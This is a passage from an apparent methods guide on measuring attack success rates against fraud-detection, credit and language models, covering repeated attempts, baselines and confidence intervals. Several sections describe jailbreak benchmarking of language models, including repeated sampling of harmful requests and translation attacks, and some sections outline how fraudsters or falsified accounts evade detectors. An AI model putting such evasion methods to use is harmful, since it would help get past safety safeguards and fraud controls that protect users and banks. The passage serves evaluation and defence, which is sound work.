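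Testers must also choose how to combine cases with unequal numbers of attempts. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, gives one formula for pooling all attempts and another for computing a rate for each case and averaging the rates. Suppose that 9 of 90 payments pass on one card and 9 of 10 on another. The pooled rate is 18 ÷ 100 = 18%, while the average of 10% and 90% is 50%. Such imbalances are common when a red team leaves each case after its first success, because the hard cases then receive most of the attempts and lower the pooled rate.

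### Several attempts at the same goal

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 392 attempts, a number that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published study, it rises to 98%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

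Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how the measured rate depends on the number of attempts. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older language model. When the model answered each request once, one of their judges marked no answers as successes. When it answered each request 100 times, the same judge marked at least one success for half of the requests. Both results would be consistent with a 0.7% chance of success per attempt for every request. At that rate, about half the requests would succeed within 100 attempts, yet a single pass through all 50 would produce no success about 70% of the time. Some of the successes may be the judge's mistakes, which also accumulate over 100 answers.

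The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true in practice. Some cases are harder than others, for example, and putting the average success rate into the formula then overstates the share of cases in which an attack will succeed at least once. An average rate of 1% could mean that every case has a 1% chance on each attempt, in which case attacks succeed in about 63% of cases within 100 attempts. It could also mean that the attack always succeeds in one case out of a hundred and never in the rest, and then the share stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

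Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by assuming that the chance of success varies between cases according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After a large number of attempts N, the share of cases with at least one success is then approximately:

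1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of cases still standing shrinks much more slowly than the simple formula implies. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of the researchers' simulations, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. If all cases were equally hard, more than 99.9% would fall within 100 attempts. Under the Beta distribution, only about 74% do, and about 89% within 1,000.

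Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per case to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth.

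A red team can repeat each attack to see how much success rates vary between attacks. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 attacks on a language model 50 times each. Many had a success rate near zero, while others worked much more often. The average of these rates estimates the ordinary single-attempt rate, which alone would not have shown this variation. Repetition is less informative for a typical fraud model, because the same features always produce the same score, so a red team has to vary the payment instead.

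Attempts also stop being independent when the bank reacts to them. In the system that Lunghi and colleagues describe, the bank blocks a card after detecting fraud, and the fraudster can test a payment only by submitting it. If the first detection blocks the card, a fraudster with a 1% chance per payment has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding with that card, and would need 100 cards to reach the 63% that the simple formula gives for 100 independent attempts. If the bank blocks the card at the third detection, the chance is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. But if the fraudster learns from each rejection, the chance of success rises with each attempt, and the simple formula understates the risk.

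### How uncertain the rate is

Even a careful test covers only a sample of the attacks that the red team could have made. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval works well for shares, including those based on few attempts. If p̂ is the observed rate in n independent attempts, the ends of the interval are the two values of p that solve:

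(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The interval contains every possible true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 540 of 900 | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% to 80% |

A bank that saw 9 of 15 attacks succeed in one quarter and 6 of 15 in the next would have little evidence that its model had improved.

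A result of zero is also uncertain. If the true success rate were 1%, a red team would see no success in 300 independent attempts about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. No success in 300 attempts therefore gives an upper limit of about 1% on the true rate, with 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact calculation to 520 prompts and gets an upper limit of 0.57%. If the true rate were one in a thousand, 520 attempts would produce no success 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 attempts.

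### Many variants of a few attacks

These calculations assume that each attempt provides separate evidence, but red teams often generate many variants of a few attack recipes. Most variants of a recipe will probably have the same result, depending on whether the recipe exploits a real weakness in the model, so variants after the first few add little new information.

Kaur borrows a standard correction from survey statistics. If each recipe has m variants, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then:

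effective number of attempts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose that the 900 attempts in the running example were 25 variants of each of 36 recipes:

| Similarity of variants (ρ) | Effective number of attempts | Approximate 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 57% to 63% |
| 0.1 | 265 | 54% to 66% |
| 1 | 36 | 44% to 74% |

These intervals are rough, and Kaur recommends modeling the groups statistically when the similarity is large. The correction matters just as much when no attempt succeeds. If the 300 failed attempts were 25 variants of each of 12 recipes, with ρ = 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 88 independent attempts, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to more than 3%.

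The same problem arises when testers sample several responses to each prompt. Kaur cites the published safety documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The share of responses that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but readers cannot calculate it because the document does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

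In the extreme case of an adaptive attack, an expert might make 100 attempts, planning each one in light of the last. Kaur and *Cortex* both count this as a single trial. If all 100 attempts fail, the result is zero successes in one trial, which by the same calculation is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95% for campaigns of that kind. To narrow the range, the red team would have to repeat the whole campaign, preferably with a different expert who knows nothing of the first campaign.

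## The baseline: what a success rate must be compared with

In the running example, 64% of the frauds get past the model after the red team's attack. That figure alone does not show what the attack achieved, because some of the frauds would have passed anyway, and others might have passed after almost any change. Separating these effects takes a baseline. Four are useful:

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
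|---|---|
| The model's error rate with no attack | How much of the failure the attack caused |
| Random or trivial changes of the same size | How much the attacker's method added to mere disturbance |
| The same attack on an earlier or undefended model | Whether a new version or a defence helped |
| The same number of plain repeated attempts | How much of the success came from trying again |

### Errors without an attack

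The model missed 100 of the 1,000 frauds before anyone altered them. Of the 64 percentage points, 10 are therefore ordinary error and 54 are due to the attack. If a report gives only the overall failure rate, a reader who knows the ordinary error rate can work out the success rate on the cases that the model had right:

attack success rate = (failure rate under attack − failure rate without attack) ÷ (1 − failure rate without attack)

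Here that is (0.64 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 60%. This is the earlier formula for robust accuracy, rearranged, and the same conditions apply.

The correction is largest for weak models. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on models for tabular data and counted every wrong answer under attack as a success. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the logistic regression was wrong 33% of the time with no attack. A reported success rate of 40% would therefore mean the attack had overturned only about 10% of the correct answers. On the breast cancer data, where a neural network was wrong less than 3% of the time without an attack, the same rate would mean it had overturned about 38%. The benchmark includes a run with changes of size zero, so readers can make this correction. Fok and colleagues did not need to correct their rate, because they attacked only frauds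 that their model had caught.

The random forest that Lunghi and colleagues attacked missed about 18% of the ordinary frauds in the simulated card data. Their learning attack had a 15% success rate over its first 300 payments, no better than this no-attack baseline, although the attack also had to get past a set of fixed rules. Over 4,000 payments, its success rate was 75%, far above the baseline.

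An attack can do worse than no attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Vicuna, an older language model, and one of their judges counted 12 of the plain requests as successes. When they translated the requests into less common languages, the same judge counted only 3, even though the attack had four chances at each request. In many of the responses the researchers read, Vicuna had just translated the request back into English.

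A very high error rate without an attack can be a sign that the test cases are wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that had succeeded, unaltered and on the first attempt, between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Some were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A fraud team whose model passes half of all unaltered frauds should likewise check the labels before blaming the model.

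### Random changes of the same size

A fraud that scores just above the threshold may pass after almost any change. To measure this effect, a red team can alter the same payments at random, within the same limits as the real attack. Suppose that random changes had got 90 of the 900 caught frauds past the model:

| Treatment of the caught frauds | Passing, of the 900 | Passing, of all 1,000 frauds |
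|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 (0%) | 100 (10%) |
| Random changes | 90 (10%) | 190 (19%) |
| Optimised attack | 540 (60%) | 640 (64%) |

Of the 900 frauds, 540 passed after the optimised attack and 90 passed after random changes, a difference of 450, or 50 percentage points. As a share of all fraud, the attack's result was 54 percentage points, of which random changes would have produced 9 and the attacker's method added 45. The 450 is a net difference, because the 90 frauds that passed after random changes may not all be among the 540.

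The credit models tested by Niewzwaag and colleagues allow this comparison on real loans. The table shows the share of defaults that each model caught:

| Model | No attack | Random corruption | Fast gradient sign method | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 73.7% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 74.8% | 69.8% | 75.1% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 73.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% |

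Random corruption lowered the logistic regression's recall by about 2 points and the gradient attack lowered it by about 11, so most of the attack's damage came from choosing the right direction. DeepFool was the most damaging attack on two of the models, but it lowered the neural network's recall no more than random corruption did. This small fall is at least as likely to mean that the attack did not work properly on the network as that the network resists a clever attacker. Without the random baseline, a bank might have assumed that the network was resistant.

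The comparison is rough because the changes differed in size. The random corruption pushed some values all the way to their minimum or maximum, while the gradient attack moved each permitted value by at most a tenth of its range. The corruption also affected every loan, including defaults that the model had missed, and may have led the model to catch a few of those. The 2-point fall is therefore a net figure and probably understates how many previously caught defaults the model missed after the corruption. A closer control would move the same values by the same amount as the gradient attack, but in randomly chosen directions.

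Random changes are a stronger baseline when the attacker can alter only a few features. If an applicant can move four figures up or down by a fixed amount, there are only 16 combinations. One random draw has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the best one, and 50 draws have a 96% chance. An optimised attack then offers little advantage except speed. Even with many features, optimisation does not guarantee an advantage. In *TabAttackBench*, the Carlini and Wagner attack, a well-known method that searches for the smallest effective change, sometimes barely beat random noise.

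Some fraudsters create a payment from scratch, so there is no original to alter. For this case, Lunghi and colleagues used a trivial attack that imitates genuine payments by drawing the amount and other details at random from a statistical model of them. They gave this baseline access to 1,000 payments or even the whole training set, while their own attack began with no data.

### The same attack on an earlier or undefended model

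When a bank adds a defence to a model, the natural baseline for judging it is the same attack on the undefended model. Zeng and colleagues include an undefended version of each model in their benchmark for this reason. After Niewzwaag and colleagues trained their logistic regression on examples from the fast gradient sign method, it detected 86.8% of defaults under that attack, up from 65.0%, but only 71.0% of unaltered defaults, down from 75.8%. Like their transformer, it had learned to recognise the attack. The training did not include DeepFool, so the rise in recall under DeepFool, from 56.2% to 74.5%, is better evidence that the defence works.

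"The same attack" should mean the same method, run from scratch on each model. If a red team just resubmits the payments that got past the old model, it learns only whether the new model catches those payments.

Both success rates must also be calculated on the same cases, which is easy to overlook when the red team attacks only the frauds that each model catches. Suppose a new version of the model in the running example misses 100 more unaltered frauds than the old one, all of them among the 540 that used to pass once altered. The same attack now gets 440 of the remaining 800 through. The success rate has fallen from 60% to 55%, but 640 frauds still pass in total, and no fraud has become harder to disguise. On the 800 frauds that both versions catch, the success rate is 55% for each version.

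### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general way to think about these problems, which is to treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a defined quantity, called an estimand in statistics. The estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a population of goals that attackers might pursue, the attacker's resources and other conditions, and a rule for combining attempts into one result. The red team's 60%, for example, estimates the probability that a fraud of the kind the bank normally catches will pass after one application of this attack. Anyone who compares two rates is comparing the probabilities they estimate.

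They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two quantities are worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that reports survival after two years for a new treatment and after three years for the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be useless. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate measures the quantity it is supposed to. A set of harmless requests labeled as harmful fails this condition, and so does a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

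Narrow confidence intervals do not guarantee either condition, since two researchers can measure different things very precisely.

### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of getting Llama 2 to answer harmful requests. The first left the request unchanged, varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, and had a success rate of 0.89. The second, an established method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, had a success rate of 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that the first method was more effective.

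But the two rates measure different things. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program passed the most promising one to the judge. For the second, the search ran for 500 steps, but the model then gave only one response. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single response did. If all requests were equally difficult, a success rate of less than 0.6% per response would be enough to produce 0.89.

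The actual rate per response was higher than that. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the first method on two versions of Llama 2, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. The second method's rate was 31%, so it might have ranked above the first if both had been judged on one response, although the two figures come from separate experiments. Another fair test would have credited the second method with the best of 392 strings it tried during its search.

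The rerun also changed the explanation for the high rate. Huang and colleagues had argued that certain settings make the model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each request at each setting and found that more random word choice hardly changed the average success rate of a single response, but spread the successes over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough when the attacker has 49 attempts. The high rate came from combining randomness with a rule that counts only the best response to each request.

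### Plain requests, repeated

If repetition can produce such high rates, a specialised attack should have to beat it. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 160 requests described above, which came from a study of 17 specialised attack methods by Chu and colleagues. That study allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but gave the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to the smallest Llama 2 model 50 times each:

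| Method, on the same model | Attempts per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0.31 |
| Plain request, repeated | 50 | 0.83 |
| Best of the 17 specialised methods | about 50 | 0.88 |

The best method seems to add 57 percentage points to the success rate of a single plain request, but it adds 5 to that of repeated plain requests. Most of the other methods had success rates below 0.6.

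The 5 points are a rough estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues could not use the same judge as the original study, though they expected the two judges to agree on most answers. They also made the model's word choice unusually random, and some of the requests were harmless. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so neither this result nor the previous one describes current models, but the lesson about measurement applies regardless of the model's age.

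Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating a plain request also works at ordinary randomness settings. They tested Llama 2 at the default setting of a popular program for running such models, and half of the plain requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, according to one judge. By the same judge's scoring, none of eight specialised attacks had a success rate above 30% on that model. But those attacks had only 1 to 25 responses per request, so the result does not show that they are worse than repetition. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting two baselines, one with a single plain attempt and one with as many plain attempts as the attack had.

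In fraud detection, resubmitting an identical payment usually achieves nothing, so the equivalent is a fraudster who tries several ordinary frauds on several stolen cards. In the running example, each has a 10% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, about the same as a single fraud that uses the red team's attack. If a report counts a fraudster as successful when any of ten altered payments passes, the success rate must therefore be well above 65% to show that the alterations helped. But repeated attempts are riskier for a fraudster than for someone typing requests to a chatbot, because the bank may block a card after detecting an attempt.

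### Choosing the victim

An attacker can also succeed more often by choosing whom to attack. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect against a baseline of victims picked at random. The study used purchases made on an e-commerce platform between 2010 and 2012, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still instructive.

The simulated attacker trains a substitute fraud detector on the purchase histories of some users. The attacker then inserts fake purchases into those histories, records how much money the substitute would let through, and trains a second model to predict that amount from a user's spending habits. The predicted amount is the user's susceptibility score. In the main test, the attacker had data on 1,921 users and attacked the 100 other users with the highest scores. The platform's detector was a one-class support vector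 machine, which learns what normal purchases look like and flags purchases that differ.

| Share of fraudulent purchases not detected | Victims picked at random | Victims picked by score |
|---|---|---|
| Random purchases | 24.3% | 38.4% |
| Purchases optimised to avoid detection | 92.8% | 98.9% |

Most of the 98.9% success rate came from optimising the purchases rather than from choosing victims by susceptibility score, which the rate alone doesn't show. Optimising the purchases added 68.5 percentage points even with random victims, while choosing the victims added 14 points for random purchases and 6 for optimised ones. Those 6 points look small as a rise of about 7% in undetected purchases, but large as an 85% fall in detected ones, from 7.2% of purchases to 1.1%. Reporting the rates with and without victim selection avoids having to choose between the two descriptions.

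The study's summaries are inconsistent. Its results section puts the last improvement at 5.5%, although the underlying figures give 6.5%, and its introduction gives 19% for the optimised attack. The abstract says the scores raise an attacker's profit by 54%, but the results show about that gain only for an attacker with the defender's full data. With data on 1,921 users, the largest amount stolen per victim rose from €2,747 to €3,602, or 31%. For random purchases, it rose from €215 to €574.

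The table's right-hand column also shows only the best results from the four kinds of model the researchers tried for predicting the score. With the weakest, a linear regression, the optimised purchases were detected more often than with random victims at every amount of attacker data they tested. The advantage of choosing victims therefore depends on how well the attacker can predict susceptibility. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer data, and later fraud research, such as Lunghi and colleagues', is about how to shape the payment rather than which victim to choose.

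### When two rates can be compared

Two success rates are comparable if they use the same definition of success, kind of cases, limits on the attacker and rule for combining attempts, and differ only in the model, defence or attack being studied. A bank can compare two fraud models by running one attack method on the frauds that both models catch. It can compare two attacks by giving them the same frauds, permitted changes and number of attempts.

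Two success rates are comparable only if the attacks handled the rules for valid inputs in the same way, as well as using the same data and the same limit on the size of changes. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on LendingClub loans in two ways. The first attack ignored the rules for a valid loan record, and discarding the invalid results afterwards left an average of 3.7 successes. The second attack followed those rules and changed only the fields a borrower could change, and it succeeded 2,832.3 times on average. The first attack produced valid records only by luck, so its count does not measure what an attacker who follows the rules can do. A bank therefore could not tell whose model was safer by comparing its own 3.7 from the first method with a competitor's 2,832.3 from the second.

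An attack may also suit one model and not another. Gradient attacks need a model whose score responds smoothly to small changes in the input, and XGBoost's does not because it is built from decision trees. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat the results of their gradient attack on XGBoost as a repeat of the no-attack baseline. Comparing them with the neural network's results would make XGBoost look robust when the attack had not really tested it.

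Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking, as it did in the tests by Feng and colleagues. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that uses a second language model to refine each request with one that repeats the request with random alterations. Against a small Llama 3.1 model, the refinement method led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five attempts, but the random method led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Both results are correct, and publishing the rate at several numbers of attempts lets readers pick the one that fits their situation.

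A comparison made under unequal conditions can still support a conclusion if the method with the advantage does worse. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, translated requests had four chances each and still succeeded less often than plain requests with one. In Huang and colleagues' study, however, the method with 392 chances did better, so the extra chances may explain the result.

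## How the rate depends on the attacker: knowledge, budget, feasible changes and adaptation

To learn how badly a fraud model could fail, a bank would have to measure the best attack a fraudster could make. Nobody knows what that attack is, so a red team runs the attacks it has. The team's success rate depends on its skill and resources as well as on the model, so it may understate how badly the model could fail but cannot overstate it.

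### Lower and upper limits

Suppose that the threat model, the cases and the definition of success are all fixed. Of all the attacks that the threat model permits, one has the highest success rate. The red team's attack is also one of the permitted attacks, so its rate cannot exceed the highest:

success rate of the tested attack ≤ success rate of the best permitted attack

In the running example, the red team got 540 of 900 frauds past the model, so the best attack succeeds at least 60% of the time. A high rate therefore shows that the model is weak, but a reader cannot tell from a low rate alone whether the model is strong or the attack was poor.

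A measured success rate is a lower limit on what attackers can achieve only if the threat model permits the tested attack. Sarkar and colleagues made a network misgrade 95% of loan applications, but partly by altering figures that applicants cannot change, so 95% is not a lower limit on what applicants could do. Sampling error also lowers the limit. A red team that succeeds in 9 of 15 attempts can be confident only that the true rate is above about 36%.

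Adding a second attack can raise the lower limit but never reduce it. Suppose another method gets 300 of the 900 frauds through, including 90 on which the first method failed. A fraudster with a copy of the model could test both methods on each payment privately and submit a version that works, which raises the limit to 630 ÷ 900 = 70%. Without a copy, the fraudster has to choose one version to submit, so the limit stays at 60%.

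A certified bound is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can exceed a certain success rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that cryptographers usually define security this way, over all attackers with a given amount of computing power.

The calculation is simple for a model that adds up weighted features. If an attacker can change feature i by at most εᵢ, and the feature has weight wᵢ, then:

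largest possible fall in the score = |w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + … + |wₙ|εₙ

Suppose a fraudster controls three features with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and can change them by up to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. The score can fall by at most 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, so any fraud that scores more than 0.9 above the threshold will still be caught after any attack within these limits. If 180 of the 900 caught frauds score that high, no such attack can succeed on more than 720 ÷ 900 = 80% of the caught frauds.

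If the fraudster can set the three features independently, the 80% is attainable, and the red team missed a quarter of the frauds it could have got through. If other rules link the features, the best attack's success rate is between 60% and 80%. Worst cases are much harder to calculate for neural networks, and certification methods often give an upper bound well above the true worst case. A certified bound also does not apply to an attacker who exceeds the stated budget.

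### Better and worse methods of attack

Two attackers with the same knowledge and permitted changes can get very different results if one searches better. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, studied this in companies that falsify their annual reports. Such a company wants to show investors higher earnings per share and to keep a low M-score, a widely used fraud score that analysts calculate from eight ratios in its accounts.

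The company needs both higher earnings per share and a low fraud score, the M-score. An attack that pursues one goal usually undermines the other. Earnings per share rise with net income, so a company can inflate them by inventing income. But the largest weight in the M-score is on the gap between net income and cash from operations, relative to total assets. Invented income brings in no cash, so it widens the gap and raises the M-score.

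Raff and colleagues altered 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. They worked with accountants and a lawyer to define realistic changes, and made each change carry through to the totals that depend on it. With each entry limited to a change of 20%, four versions of the attack gave these results:

| What the attack tried to improve | Reports with higher earnings and a lower fraud score |
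|---|---|
| Fraud score only | 2.7% |
| Average of the two goals | 3.9% |
| Earnings only | 10.9% |
| Whichever goal was further behind | 66.0% |

The reports, the fraud score and the permitted changes were the same in all four rows. A red team that had only the averaging method would have reported a success rate of 4% and might have called the M-score robust. Averaging failed because the two measures can differ in scale by a factor of 1,000, so one of them dominates the average. The best method first puts the measures on a similar scale, then focuses each step on the goal that is doing worse.

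The 66% success rate counts every case in which earnings rose and the M-score fell, however slightly. Analysts treat a score above −1.78 as a sign of manipulation, but a company whose score fell from 1.0 to 0.8, still far above that threshold, would count as a success. The rate therefore doesn't measure the share of false reports that would escape suspicion. Raff and colleagues note that auditors would also still have to approve the accounts.

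The researchers see some good news in the 66%, because attacks on deep neural networks often succeed more often. They suggest that a fraud score built on a few ratios leaves an attacker little room. This may be true, but 66% is only a lower limit, and their own results show that the best method missed some successes:

| Largest change to any entry | Earnings only | Whichever goal was further behind |
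|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.3% | 49.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 61.2% |
| 20% | 10.9% | 66.0% |
| 40% | 8.9% | 63.8% |

A company that may change each entry by 40% can still choose to stop at 20%. The best possible attack therefore cannot do worse with the larger limit, so its success rate at 40% must be at least 66.0%, not 63.8%. Any red team can check whether its success rate falls when the budget grows. If it does, the team's method is missing attacks that would have worked.

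Raff and colleagues suggest that the linear models common in accounting could make provable limits on attacks possible. The simple sum above would not be enough to set such a limit for the M-score because, although the score is linear in its eight ratios, each ratio divides one altered figure by another.

### Attacks that follow the rules of the data

Simonetto and colleagues designed their Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) to search well among valid records. It handles four kinds of rule: features the attacker cannot change, minimum and maximum values, data types such as categories, and relations between features.

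CAA first runs a fast gradient attack that moves a record step by step towards the wrong answer, shortens the steps when progress stalls, and recalculates any feature that depends on others. If this fails, CAA starts a slower genetic search, which repeatedly combines and varies a population of altered records, favouring those that come closest to fooling the model with small changes and few broken rules. "Adaptive" in the name refers to the changing step size, not to tailoring the attack to a particular defence.

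The researchers compared CAA with its two stages run separately and with three older attacks. The results below are for one of their credit models, a network called RLN. The last column follows from the published recall figures:

| Attack | Handles relations between features | Defaults still caught | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 68.3% | – |
| LowProFool, a gradient attack | No | 68.3% | 0% |
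| CPGD, a gradient attack | Yes | 68.3% | 0% |
| BF*, a search | No | 38.9% | 43% |
| CAA's genetic search alone | Yes | 0.8% | 99% |
| CAA's gradient attack alone | Yes | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| CAA | Yes | 0.0% | 100% |

Two attacks had a success rate of zero against a model that CAA defeated every time. Ignoring the rules cannot be the only reason they failed, because one of them, CPGD, takes the rules into account. More computing time did not guarantee a better result either. BF* ran for 147 seconds and did far worse than CAA's gradient attack, which took about one second.

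The best method also varied with the model and the data. On a dataset of network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), the gradient attack had no success against any of the five networks. The genetic search had a success rate of 57% against one and 100% against another. Across all the datasets, the gradient attack succeeded on 477 records where the other two leading methods failed, and the genetic search did so on 953. Combining the two therefore raised the lower limit, but not to the maximum, since BF* still did slightly better than CAA on the credit model STG.

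In their later benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the rules. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to these attacks was unrelated to resistance to attacks that follow the rules. When models were trained with both adversarial training and synthetic data, the two were related for three of the five network designs. A bank that compared models using only attacks that ignore the rules could therefore easily choose one that is more vulnerable to attacks that follow them.

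The researchers conclude that attacks that ignore the rules make models look more robust than they are, even though an attacker with fewer restrictions should do better. This is probably because the benchmark counts invalid records as failed attacks, so an attack that ignores the rules wastes many of its attempts.

### Larger budgets

An attack budget has several parts, and increasing one of them may have no effect while increasing another changes the result completely. Simonetto and colleagues varied three parts of CAA's budget on the botnet data. Allowing larger changes to each record made little difference, and extra gradient steps made none. Extra rounds of genetic search were devastating for some models:

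| Rounds of genetic search | Success rate against RLN | Success rate against TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 0% |
| 200 | more than 59% | about 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | about 0% |

A red team that stopped at 100 rounds would have rated the two networks about equally secure, but after 1,000 rounds one had failed completely. The zero success rate against TabTransformer is more convincing after 1,000 rounds, though it still covers only one attack method.

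Larger changes mattered more in the benchmark's phishing test, in which models detect fraudulent web addresses. The standard limit on the size of changes was 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At this limit, a TabNet network with adversarial training caught 91.8% of the phishing addresses. At a limit of 5, this network caught none, but a version that Simonetto and colleagues had also trained on synthetic data caught more than 40%.

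A limit of 5 is very large. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can move 25 of the 63 features across their full range. The fall to zero may therefore be weak evidence about real phishing sites, but it shows why a figure like 91.8% should be reported with the attacker's budget.

Most attackers can easily get more computing time, so a red team that can test a model in private has little reason to stop early. A card fraudster without a copy of the model can run fewer tests, because each one is a real payment.

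### What the attacker knows

Lunghi and colleagues built their attack, FRAUD-RLA, for a fraudster who knows roughly how fraud detection works but does not have the bank's model. Its reinforcement-learning program chooses each payment, favouring the kinds the bank has accepted while still trying new ones.

The bank's model also uses features that a fraudster may not know or control, such as summaries of the customer's past payments and earlier activity at the payment terminal. Some earlier studies assumed that the fraudster had put malware on the customer's device to read the payment history. Lunghi and colleagues consider this much harder to do at scale than stealing or cloning cards.

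The table compares FRAUD-RLA's success rates on simulated card payments, averaged over its first 4,000 attempts, with those of the attacks that imitate genuine payments:

| Features hidden from the attacker | Random forest: best imitation | Random forest: FRAUD-RLA | Neural network: best imitation | Neural network: FRAUD-RLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Terminal history | 57% | 53% | 60% | 91% |
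| Customer history | 66% | 74% | 75% | 92% |
| Both histories | 26% | 28% | 33% | 97% |

The attacker in the last row most resembles an ordinary fraudster with a stolen card. Hiding both histories reduced FRAUD-RLA's success rate against the random forest from 75% to 28%, barely better than imitation, but the same attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the neural network. The two models had almost the same recall on ordinary frauds, 82% and 81%, so their performance without an attack did not predict this difference.

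FRAUD-RLA did slightly better against the neural network when it controlled fewer features. This is consistent with the lower-limit argument, which concerns the best possible attack. FRAUD-RLA starts with no data, so it has more to learn when it must choose every value itself, and it had only 4,000 payments to learn from.

Extra information did not always help the attacker. When the attacker could see the customer's history but not change it, the success rate against the random forest was 73%, compared with 74% when the history was hidden. The researchers attribute this to their simulator, which generates customers and terminals independently, so seeing one set of features reveals nothing about how to choose the others. On real card data, seeing the fixed features seemed to help, although the researchers call for more tests. For the imitation attacks, a sample of 1,000 genuine payments was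 about as useful as the whole training set.

The attack also uses up more resources than its success rate suggests. With no features hidden, about 1,000 of the 4,000 payments failed against the random forest. If the fraudster lost a card with each failure, few criminals would have enough cards to learn this way. The bank's data in the experiment was also unusual, with as many frauds as honest payments. The model apparently stayed the same throughout the attack, whereas a real bank would probably have updated it before an attacker had made 4,000 attempts.

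Knowing about a second control can matter as much as knowing the model. Raff and colleagues tested their altered reports on another fraud score, the S-score, which the attack had not targeted. With the limit at 20%, 37% of the reports improved on earnings and both fraud scores. That share rose to 62% when the researchers added the S-score to the attack's goals, so the second score protected investors and regulators much better when the company was unaware of it.

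### Four attacks on three credit models

Niewzwaag and colleagues give the fullest comparison of attacks on credit models. They ran the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, DeepFool and random corruption on their three LendingClub models. The attacks could alter only income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and utilisation, loan purpose and postcode.

Limiting which features can change does not ensure that the changes are plausible. The two gradient methods could move each feature they were allowed to change by a tenth of its range, and incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling the data but do not list the cut-offs. If they kept the highest income, a tenth of the range would be about $870,000, almost twelve times the average income. They describe their attacks as stylised and note that the experiment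 does not include lenders' verification of applications.

DeepFool did the most damage to the transformer. Recall on defaults fell from 0.759 to 0.505, so the model missed about a third of the defaults it had previously caught. Accuracy fell by only five percentage points, from 0.824 to 0.774.

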